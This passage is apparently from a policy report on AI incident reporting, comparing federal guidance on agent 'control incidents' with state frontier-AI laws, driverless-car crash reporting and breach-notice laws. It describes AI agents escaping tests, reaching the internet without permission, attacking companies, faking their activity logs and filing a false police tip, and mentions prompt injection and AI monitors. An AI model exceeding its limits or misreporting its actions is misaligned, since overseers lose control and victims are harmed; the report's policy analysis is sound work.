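The day after the task force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through its AI center, published the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The center, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration's AI Action Plan had already called for adding AI to existing incident response practices, as *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) noted in May.

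NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It defines a *control incident* as one in which:

- one or more agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker instructed them to take; and
- those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

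The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

Most of the 2026 events would probably qualify. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and this would have counted even though the company knew of no outside victim. Anthropic considers its models' intrusions closer to an operational failure, but that would not exclude them, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. Hoefer also thinks the visa applications fit the definition well. The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked the model to invent its own tasks and could argue that the model was following instructions, although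 the tip presumably broke an implicit limit.

The word "significant" will cause disputes because the agencies leave a common severity score to future work and, for now, ask each organization to set its own criteria. Two companies could experience the same event and only one might call it an incident.

A control incident also differs from a *cybersecurity incident*, which federal law defines as an event that unlawfully endangers information or an information system, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorized bank transfer, or moves a machine it was told to leave alone, may cause a control incident without any hacking. A person who steals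 a model's weights causes a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because no agent did anything uninstructed.

The agencies define near-misses separately. One example would probably be an agent that tries to reach the internet but is stopped by a firewall. Hoefer argues that collecting near-miss reports could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It could also help officials distinguish new kinds of failure from those that ordinary security practice already handles.

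CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If so, the agencies will need the common severity score soon. Without it, they will have no consistent way to decide which reports to read first.

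### Evidence, logs and the people who receive the reports

The federal guidance covers the investigation and record-keeping that the state laws leave out, though only as recommendations. According to Hoefer, it advises companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Tamper-resistant logs would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents faked parts of their own activity records.

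The agencies also ask companies to verify that their containment works before they restart agents. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed its evaluations in July. According to CyberScoop, the guidance also calls for senior executives, once they know the risks, to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. After the June alert, on-call staff at OpenAI had advised that an evaluation could continue.

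The agencies also recommend that companies not rely on AI systems alone to monitor and restrain the agents under test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this, because people cannot read so much data. That volume may make AI monitors unavoidable, but companies cannot report incidents that the monitors miss.

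Three of the ten practices concern reporting and ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer describes channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for both incidents and near-misses. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance does ask companies to open channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so such a channel would have been little use until OpenAI came forward.

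Companies may also hesitate to report incidents because of who might see the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA, which runs it, has no power over airlines. Among the three agencies, NIST seems closest to that role because it writes standards. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at NIST's CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might reasonably suspect that anything it told NIST would reach the task force that had threatened it in October.

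### One event under two definitions

The federal definition depends on what the agent did, while the state definition depends mostly on how much harm followed.

| | Federal control incident | State critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Did an agent exceed its operator's limits without instruction? | Did one of four listed events occur? |
| Harm required | None | Death or injury for theft of weights or loss of control; mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage for a catastrophe; none for deception, but it must show increased catastrophic risk |
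| A person directs the model to cause the harm | Not covered | Can be covered |
| Models covered | Agents, with no computing threshold | Frontier models |
| Near-misses | Defined separately, and companies are asked to report them | Only some cases of deception |
| Duty to report | None | Yes |

Suppose a developer assigns an agent to tidy files on one server. The agent moves to a second server, which holds the weights of a frontier model, and copies them.

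1. **The agent acts on its own.** The security team finds the copy within an hour, and nobody is hurt. This is a control incident, because the agent went beyond its task without instruction. It is not a critical safety incident, because the access to the weights caused no death or injury and the agent did not deceive anyone.
2. **A criminal directs the agent.** Hidden instructions on a web page tell the agent to copy the weights and send them out. The criminal uses them to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. This is a critical safety incident in all three states. It is not primarily a control incident, because the guidance treats an action that an attacker directed as instructed.

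The agent copies the same file in both versions. If it had sent the weights to the criminal without being told to and the same injury had followed, both definitions would apply.

CISA would presumably still want the second version reported as a cyberattack. But a company that relied only on the October guidance to decide what to report would have no control incident to report. Neither definition is a stricter version of the other, because the federal one is much better at catching early warnings and the state one covers harm that people cause with stolen models.

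### Whether the guidance could replace a state report

The guidance could replace a state report only through the states' designation clauses. Being voluntary does not disqualify it in California, where Cal OES may designate guidance documents as well as binding rules.

The guidance would arguably also serve the required purpose of addressing catastrophic risk, since one form of that risk is a model that evades its developer's control. A critic could object that the agencies wrote the guidance for misbehaving AI agents, while catastrophic risk also includes a person using a model to build a weapon.

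That objection becomes stronger when Cal OES has to decide whether the reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal definition is stricter on loss of control, since it requires no injury. It is also mostly stricter on deception, because it covers a model that compromises human oversight by deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, whether or not the episode shows greater catastrophic risk. The guidance is weaker on the theft of weights by a person, and on catastrophes, because it leaves out a model that helps someone build a weapon at that person's request.

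Cal OES should therefore not designate the guidance as it stands for all four triggers. It might designate the guidance for loss of control and deception alone, if SB 53 allows a partial designation. The guidance also does not require any reports that a developer could copy to New York. Illinois would be the hardest of the three states to satisfy, because it accepts only a federal standard that requires independent audits, and the guidance merely encourages companies to work with outside auditors. The six companies' promise to hire auditors does not solve this, because it is not a federal standard.

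For now, a developer that reports only to a federal agency takes a legal risk. If it emails CISA on Monday about the hospital attack, it still has not met any state reporting duty. The email would also help prove that the company reasonably believed on Monday that an incident had occurred, so it would be hard to argue that the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois started later. A large developer that missed both deadlines could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation.

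Designation would bring different difficulties. A developer that opted in would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the federal standard, but the agencies wrote that standard as flexible advice. They qualify some practices with "where possible," and whether others apply may depend on the incident's severity. A company could struggle to know what it had to do, and the Attorney General could struggle to prove a violation. The agencies also expect new technical methods to change the details of the document, which is marked version 1.0, so Cal OES would have to check each revision against California's triggers.

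### Candid reports and later lawsuits

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Encouragement matters more if near-misses are included, because a company would be reporting a failure that harmed nobody and that no outsider would otherwise discover. Its account could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer warns. The longer records that the federal agencies ask for, such as a root-cause analysis, increase this legal risk far more than the four items on a state form.

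After initial threats, the task force tried reassurance. In mid-November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials at the meeting argued that existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software company with a news page, and its account relies on an unnamed administration official, so the details may be unreliable.

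Even if the account is accurate, the relief would be limited. The task force only advised the agencies, and each would have to decide what to do. Advice to federal agencies cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. California, for example, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under state statutes. A 12-month limit is another weakness, because lawsuits often begin later than that. Company lawyers would probably want Congress to protect the reports by statute before letting engineers write freely.

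The opposing concern is that confidential, voluntary reports leave the public and the states uninformed. The secrecy of the June framework has already drawn this kind of criticism. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. Those complaints are about the rules for reviewing models, but a confidential incident report would conceal more, since outsiders might not know the incident had happened. The guidance includes public sharing among its ten practices, but the company decides whether to do it.

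Much of this conflict disappears if developers report the basic facts of an incident separately from their analysis of why safeguards failed. A state office needs the date, a short description and enough detail to warn people in danger, and a developer can supply these without admitting fault. Confidentiality is most valuable for the analysis, which could go to a federal body that cannot punish developers. Victims may need that analysis to prove negligence, so keeping it confidential would still make lawsuits harder for them unless they could obtain the underlying logs by other means.

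### Whether federal agencies share with the states

All three channels Hoefer describes lead to federal agencies. The guidance is advice to companies, so it does not require those agencies to pass reports on to Cal OES, New York's DIGIT or the two Illinois offices.

CISA already works with state governments on ordinary cybersecurity. In a federal filing about its incident reporting portal, CISA describes interacting with state and local governments, among others, to share useful security information with the public. A state official might therefore receive a general warning based on a company's report. That warning may not name the developer, and CISA does not promise in the filing to give state offices a copy of the report.

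Information can move more easily from the states to the federal government than the other way. California and New York allow, but do not require, their officials to pass incident reports to federal agencies. A state office that wants a federal report depends on the federal agency or the company to share it.

The federal agencies could limit sharing through the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of labels that show how far recipients may pass a document on. They published the October guidance under the label that lets anyone share it, and they could put a stricter one on a report sent only to state emergency offices. The labels are not law, however, so each state would first have to check that its public records act protects reports that come from a federal agency rather than from the developer.

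## Driverless car crashes: reports to both California and the federal government

The October 2026 guidance asks companies to tell federal agencies about AI incidents, but those agencies are not required to tell the states. Companies testing driverless cars in California, by contrast, have had to report crashes to both the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since 2021. Each agency had its own threshold and deadline until April 2026, when California adopted the federal report.

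### What the federal order requires

NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects, because manufacturers must recall vehicles whose defects pose an unreasonable risk. Its older reporting rules did not suit driverless cars. Companies reported only quarterly, and only if someone had alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems. In June 2021 the agency served a new order on 108 companies, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2021).

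The version in force since June 16, 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems* do all the driving, at least in some conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human stays in charge. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. The deadline depends on severity:

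- **Five calendar days** if the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car had an automated driving system, a tow-away also counts.
- **The 15th of the following month** for other crashes of automated driving systems that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage. Cheaper crashes count only if the car hit another vehicle or an object, or if no other vehicle was involved.

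The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. This is stricter than the reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois, under which a company can argue that its evidence was still too weak. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

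NHTSA publishes the reports, reasoning that police reports and crash databases already contain most of the information. Companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and specific parts of the narrative.

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. NHTSA extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes. The change gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's objection to hurried deadlines, though a stolen AI model, unlike a crash, may still be in use when it is reported.

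### California's rule, before and after April 2026

California's old rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, applied to cars on a testing permit. Companies had 10 days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. This duty ended once the DMV gave a company a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, although companies still sent the DMV crash data, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

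The DMV closed this gap on April 28, 2026. A company with either kind of permit must now send it the full federal crash report for every reportable crash in California, on the federal deadlines.

| | Federal order since June 2025 | California until April 2026 | California now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | Automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance | Autonomous cars on test permits | Autonomous cars on test or deployment permits |
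| Least serious reportable crash | Over $1,000 in damage, with exceptions for cheaper crashes | Any damage | Same as federal |
| Deadline | 5 days from notice, or the 15th of the next month | 10 days from the crash | Same as federal |
| Publication | Yes, apart from approved redactions | Reports publicly available | Not specified in the collision rule |

### One crash in Santa Monica

At 2:29 p.m. one day in February 2026, a Waymo car crossing a Santa Monica intersection on a green light collided with an SUV that had made a wide right turn. Waymo reported property damage and no injuries. The federal entry appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which republishes NHTSA's data.

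If no air bag went off and no vehicle was towed, the federal report was due on Monday, March 16, because the 15th fell on a Sunday. Waymo would have had to report the crash to the DMV within 10 days if the car was on a testing permit, but not if it was in commercial service under a deployment permit. If the same crash happened today, Waymo would have to send the DMV the federal report by the federal deadline under either permit. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, has separate requirements that the new rules leave in place, according to Inside Global Tech.

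The public California and federal records of the same crash are hard to match. The federal entry gives the month, city, car model and speed (14 mph), but the day and street names are redacted. California's old form had fields for the names and addresses of the people involved and a full account of how the collision happened. A researcher with both might have to match them by the time of day and the description of the crash.

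### What Cruise told each authority

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to both authorities.

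- **To the DMV**, it showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. The State Assembly's account describes claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging.
- **To NHTSA**, it filed the one-day report and the 10-day update that the order then required. Neither mentioned the dragging, as the Products Liability Law Reporter recounts. Cruise disclosed it in another update the following month.

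On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. In its order, the DMV said it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).

The federal penalties came about a year later. Under a consent order that NHTSA announced on September 30, 2024, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million within 30 days. It also had to write a corrective action plan, submit regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. The company had reviewed its earlier reports and amended four to add missing details about what the driving system did. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors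 that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

### What the second authority added

Having a second authority involved helped in the Cruise case because officials at two agencies talked to each other, which is how the DMV learned about the dragging. The DMV could not have learned about it from Cruise's October filings to NHTSA, which left it out, as did the video Cruise showed the DMV. None of the state frontier laws requires agencies to have such a conversation.

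The two agencies also had different powers, and either one alone would have left part of the problem unsolved. The DMV could take Cruise's cars off California's streets within weeks, but a state permit could not govern cars in Texas or Arizona. NHTSA's powers over defects and false reports covered the whole country but took much longer to use, and the federal penalty came 11 months after the state had acted.

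Before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new rules let the DMV limit a company's hours, area or number of cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

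The new collision rule probably would not have caught the omission by itself, since the DMV would have received a copy of the same incomplete report. The rule is useful because it lets the California DMV ask companies with deployed fleets for more, including video, sensor data and the commands that the driving system issued. Companies must keep, for three years, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. But the examples in the rule also concentrate on those 30 seconds, and Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. Officials may request other relevant information, but they would have to think of asking what the car did afterwards.

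### Two records that do not add up

State Assembly staff counted 1,352 driverless car crashes in California since 2021, using NHTSA's data even though they were preparing a hearing on the state's own regulator. *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, by Alam, Zhang and colleagues, analyzes 970 publicly available DMV reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026, a smaller number over more than twice as many years.

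Much of the difference arose because the old rules required companies to report crashes of deployed cars to the federal government but not to California. The federal total may also be too high, because before June 2025 a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator might each have reported the same crash. Anyone combining the records has to remove those duplicates, drop crashes outside California and those involving only driver assistance, and then match the remaining reports despite the missing dates and streets.

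NHTSA found that repeated reports had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that two reports described the same crash. It now accepts one report per crash from any of the responsible companies. A company with materially different information must still file its own, and NHTSA encourages it to cite the earlier report's number. The rule keeps what made the second witness useful in the bird-strike study without requiring duplicate reports. The change, along with other cuts, helped reduce the estimated burden on companies from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

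The state records have also been difficult to use because they mix form fields, checkboxes and free text. Alam and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to turn them into a dataset. The DMV now requires a standard electronic file containing every category in the federal report, so matching state and federal reports should become much easier for crashes after April 2026.

### Closer rules, with some losses

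Now that California has aligned its rules with the federal order, some minor crashes no longer require a report to either authority. If another driver bumps a test car from behind, causing $600 in damage and no injuries, no crash report is required, because the damage is below $1,000 and the test car did not hit anything. The DMV used to require one. Such crashes may be common. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous car were the largest group that Alam and colleagues found, with 266 of the 970 reports, though the share with minor damage is unclear. Fewer state reports after April 2026 would therefore not prove that the cars had become safer.

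California's rules also cover the possibility that the federal order ends or changes. The order lasts only three years from April 2025, although NHTSA has announced plans to make its reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq. If NHTSA rescinds the order, companies must keep reporting to the DMV under the June 2025 version. An earlier draft of the state rules would have moved companies to California's own deadlines, including 24 hours for injuries, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department chose consistency with the established process. If NHTSA only revises the order, deployed fleets follow the revised version.

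California has in effect copied the federal rule where the two overlapped, but it still requires information that the federal order does not. Companies must report how many miles their cars drive, which allows researchers to calculate crash rates. They must also report *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, in person or remotely. The DMV previously learned of these events only through social media and the news. An immobilized car can block an ambulance without touching anything, so crash reports would not cover it.

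### How far the comparison goes

A crash is a physical impact at a known place and time, so NHTSA can define it in a sentence. Companies rarely need to decide what a car intended or how much a collision increased the risk of catastrophe, but AI developers have to make both kinds of judgment under the state frontier laws. NHTSA's broad definition of notice works partly because it is usually clear whether a crash happened. If a news story alleged that an AI agent had deceived its developer, the developer would still need to investigate to determine whether a reportable event had occurred.

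Crashes are also frequent. Companies reported 927 to NHTSA in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing, enough to reveal patterns such as cars braking too hard. Anthropic's search of its test records found only four intrusions. Analysts could learn a lot from each one, but four are too few to calculate a trend.

California has jurisdiction over a crash in San Francisco, which usually leaves a damaged car and another driver who can contradict the company. An AI agent's intrusion can affect computers in several states, and two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed. The DMV also controls a permit that companies need to operate, whereas no state office can suspend a frontier model over an incident report. Yet Cruise left out the most important fact about a crash, even though the crash was plainly reportable, the victim survived and there was video. Clear reporting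 triggers get companies to file, but the agency needs other evidence to check whether a report is complete.

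## Data breach notices: fifty state laws and no general federal one

California could copy the federal crash report, but no federal model exists for most data breaches. Every state requires companies to notify the people affected by a breach, while Congress requires this only in certain industries. Companies have therefore dealt with overlapping state rules for more than twenty years, and researchers have tried to measure whether those rules work.

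### How one state's law became fifty

California passed the first breach law, SB 1386, in 2002. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, later credited its passage to a string of accidents, including a spelling error and a page-three news story. No other state followed for two years. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had bought people's records from it. ChoicePoint first notified only Californians, because only California required it to, and notified people elsewhere after officials in other states objected.

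Other states quickly followed. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) count eight more states with laws in force in 2005, another 19 in 2006 and 45 in all by the end of 2009. They note that state legislators often copy one another because a bill that has worked elsewhere is easier to defend. The last states passed their laws in 2018.

The state where the victim lives determines which law applies. An Oregon retailer that loses a Californian's data has to follow California's law, so a company with customers nationwide may have to follow fifty different state laws.

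### Four current statutes

The state laws share California's basic design but differ in the details. All four statutes below cover a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number or medical information.

| | California | New York | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers an email address with its password | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applies if a hacker sees data without taking it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
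| Exception when harm is unlikely | None | Only for accidental disclosure by someone with authorized access | None | Yes, after an investigation and consultation with law enforcement |
| Deadline for telling people | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Notice to the attorney general | Above 500 residents, within 15 days of telling them | For any number of residents | From 250 residents, within 30 days | From 500 residents, within 30 days |

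Davis Wright Tremaine's *California* confirms that the state has no harm threshold. California had no fixed deadline for breach notices until January 2026, when a 30-day limit took effect. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that companies may still delay for the needs of law enforcement or to determine the scope of the breach. The deadline for notifying the attorney general is also new, although the duty to do so dates from 2012, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*.

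Suppose an online store in Ohio has 400 customers in each of the four states. On Monday, March 1, 2027, it determines that a hacker has copied their names and driver's license numbers.

- **By March 31**, the store must write to its customers in California, New York and Florida, and report to the Texas attorney general.
- **By April 30**, it must write to its Texas customers.
- **In New York**, it must also notify the attorney general, the Department of State and the State Police.
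- **In California and Florida**, it does not have to tell the attorney general, because 400 customers are too few.

Small changes in the facts change who must be notified. If the hacker opened the file but did not copy it, the store would still have to notify customers in New York and Florida, but arguably not in California or Texas. If the file held only email addresses and passwords, the store would not have to notify its Texas customers.

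Under Florida's exception, if the police caught the hacker before he could use the file, the store might decide that harm was unlikely and not notify its Florida customers. It would then have to send the attorney general its written reasons within 30 days. Oddly, with only 400 Florida customers affected, the attorney general would hear about the breach only if the store decided not to tell those customers.

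The store's simplest choice is to write to all 1,600 customers by March 31. In practice, the strictest state deadline becomes the national deadline, and Texans get their letters a month earlier than Texas law requires.

Following the strictest state law works when one state asks for more than another, but not when two states' laws contradict each other. Schwartz (2009) points out in *Preemption and Privacy* that Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in their letters, while New York requires them to list the types of information taken. California requires a section headed "What Happened." A company with customers in Massachusetts and either of the other states therefore needs a separate letter for Massachusetts. Schwartz sees little privacy benefit in such differences.

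### Health and finance: state laws that accept a federal notice

Federal rules set a standard in a few industries. Since 2009, federal law has required health providers and insurers to notify patients of a breach within 60 days of discovering it. They must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services, at the same time for breaches affecting 500 or more people and once a year for smaller ones. They don't have to notify anyone if a documented risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised.

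The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act sets minimum federal privacy standards for financial companies. Federal guidance under the act tells banks to warn customers when misuse of their data has occurred or is reasonably possible. Since May 2024, many nonbank financial companies, including lenders, have had to report breaches affecting at least 500 consumers to the FTC within 30 days.

Because these federal rules leave most state law in place, a health insurer could owe the same patient two letters. State legislators dealt with this in different ways:

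- **California** accepts the federal rules only on what the letter says. The insurer must still meet California's 30-day deadline.
- **New York** requires no second letter to people who have already received one under the federal health or finance rules, but the insurer must still notify the state offices. When it reports a breach to the federal health department, it must send that report to the attorney general within five business days.
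- **Florida** treats a company that follows its main federal regulator's notice rules as complying with the state's. Sending the attorney general a copy of the notice in time also satisfies the duty to report to the state.

Florida's approach is the simplest for companies, but it gives up the state's shorter deadline. An insurer could take up to 60 days to warn a Floridian about a breach but would have only 30 to warn a Californian about the same one. New York does not require the second letter but still makes sure that its attorney general learns of the breach.

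These provisions are forerunners of the designation clauses in the state frontier laws, and New York's resembles the rule under which developers would have to send a copy to DIGIT. But the breach laws automatically accept binding federal rules that already exist, whereas under the frontier laws officials first have to find a federal standard and decide whether it is good enough.

Canada offers a precedent for Cal OES's decision on whether to designate a federal standard under SB 53. Canada's national privacy law exempts provinces whose own laws are "substantially similar," a test much like SB 53's "substantially equivalent," though in Canada the national government judges the provinces. According to Schwartz, Canada's industry department published its criteria, which include ten privacy principles, independent oversight and limits on how companies use data. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta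 all qualified. Cal OES could publish similar criteria before anyone asks it to make a designation.

### Whether the notices reduce identity theft

Legislators hoped that breach notices would prevent identity theft, because people who received one could close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies would improve security to avoid having to send one.

Romanosky and colleagues tested whether breach notice laws reduce identity theft, using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped into six-month periods. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one. They controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

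The estimate is fragile. An earlier draft put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. With thefts measured per 100,000 people instead, the reduction fell to about 4.1% and was only marginally significant. A still earlier version, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no significant effect.

The estimated effect also seems large for a letter that many people ignore. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by the ChoicePoint breach signed up for the free credit monitoring the company offered. The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including stolen wallets, and the published study attributes at most 35% of known cases to company breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7% fall in all complaints would mean that breach-related theft fell by about a sixth.

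*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) examines individual provisions of the laws separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states without it, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft complaints.

| Provision | Average change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Covers encrypted data if the thief may also have the key | −11.5% |
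| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Consumers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The figures for encrypted data and regulators are slightly smaller than those Wei and Heim cite from Kesari's work. Results also varied a lot around the averages, and complaints rose in some states that adopted laws late, including Texas and Florida. Kesari suggests that national companies may already have been following the early states' rules, so later laws changed little. If so, the strictest-rule effect in the Ohio example also occurs in practice.

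The last row is surprising, because one might expect a law without exceptions to protect people better. Kesari's explanation is that companies usually have to investigate a breach before they can claim it is harmless, and the investigation, or the systems it requires, may improve their security.

Kesari reports that Sullivan and Maniff, using data to 2015 and a different method, found the opposite effects for deadlines, encryption rules and exceptions for low-risk breaches. Both studies found that notice to state regulators is followed by fewer complaints, which makes that the best-supported result in the table.

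Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies had significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them, and were more likely to appoint executives with expertise in information technology. This disagreement is difficult to settle by counting breaches because, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned, the laws force companies to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the count can rise even while security improves.

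Breach notice laws probably did some good overall, and requiring companies to notify a regulator seems to have helped more than requiring them to notify only consumers. The evidence for the basic duty to notify consumers is weak enough that one could reasonably doubt it had any effect.

### Why Congress has not passed a general law

Schwartz describes a pattern he calls *defensive preemption*, a term borrowed from scholars of environmental law. When states pass new rules, companies that used to oppose any regulation ask Congress for a single federal law to replace them. Microsoft called for a national privacy law in 2005 and said it should preempt state laws. Many companies wanted a federal law because it would preempt state laws, which was the main reason consumer advocates opposed one.

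Preemption has not always been a problem. In 1988, after a newspaper published a list of videos that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented, Congress quickly passed a law protecting video rental records. The law allowed states to pass stronger protections, and nobody at the joint hearing on the bill discussed preemption. According to Schwartz, this was because most video shops were small businesses with a single location, so differences between state laws hardly affected them.

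Companies with customers in every state care much more. After the retailer TJX disclosed a breach of at least 45.7 million card accounts, members of Congress introduced a series of bills in 2007, but none became law. General breach bills failed again in 2011 and 2014. By then nearly every state had its own law, and a federal law repeating the basic duty to notify would have given most consumers nothing new. Kesari makes the same argument today and recommends that any federal statute set a floor that includes provisions some states lack.

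The same dispute then held up broader privacy bills, which would govern how companies collect and use personal data. Draft Senate bills by Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had much in common. But *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws* (2020) shows that Wicker's draft would have replaced state privacy laws, and only Cantwell's would have let individuals sue.

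The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have left state breach laws in place, so even its passage would not have produced a national breach notice. The bill was a compromise that would have preempted most state privacy laws and given individuals a right to sue. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *A Faustian Bargain*, gave it a B+, a high grade by his standards for Congress. It passed a House committee 53 to 2 but never reached the floor. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California law.

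In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of that House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. The committee canceled its vote that June. House Republican leaders objected to the bill, and civil rights groups had withdrawn their support after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. Preemption and the right to sue were also in dispute.

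In 2026 House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state privacy laws with a national standard. Critics at a June hearing said it would weaken existing protections, according to the news agency IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Later that month, leading House members reached a bipartisan agreement on a children's internet safety bill that includes some privacy and data broker provisions. Changes to the bill were meant to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). By September, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills, but there was still no general federal privacy or breach law.

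### Ceilings with limits

Schwartz accepted that Congress would sometimes preempt state law, and he suggested ways to limit the damage:

- **Preempt conduct, not a whole subject.** A 2003 federal law tells credit bureaus how to place fraud alerts on people's files. On that point it preempts state rules about the specific conduct it requires, so states can still regulate other aspects of identity theft.
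- **Let one state differ.** The Clean Air Act sets a federal ceiling for vehicle emissions but allows California to exceed it, and other states may adopt California's standard.
- **Make preemption expire.** Schwartz proposes a ten-year limit. When some preemption clauses on credit reporting were about to lapse in 2004, the industry had to negotiate, and consumers gained new protections in return.

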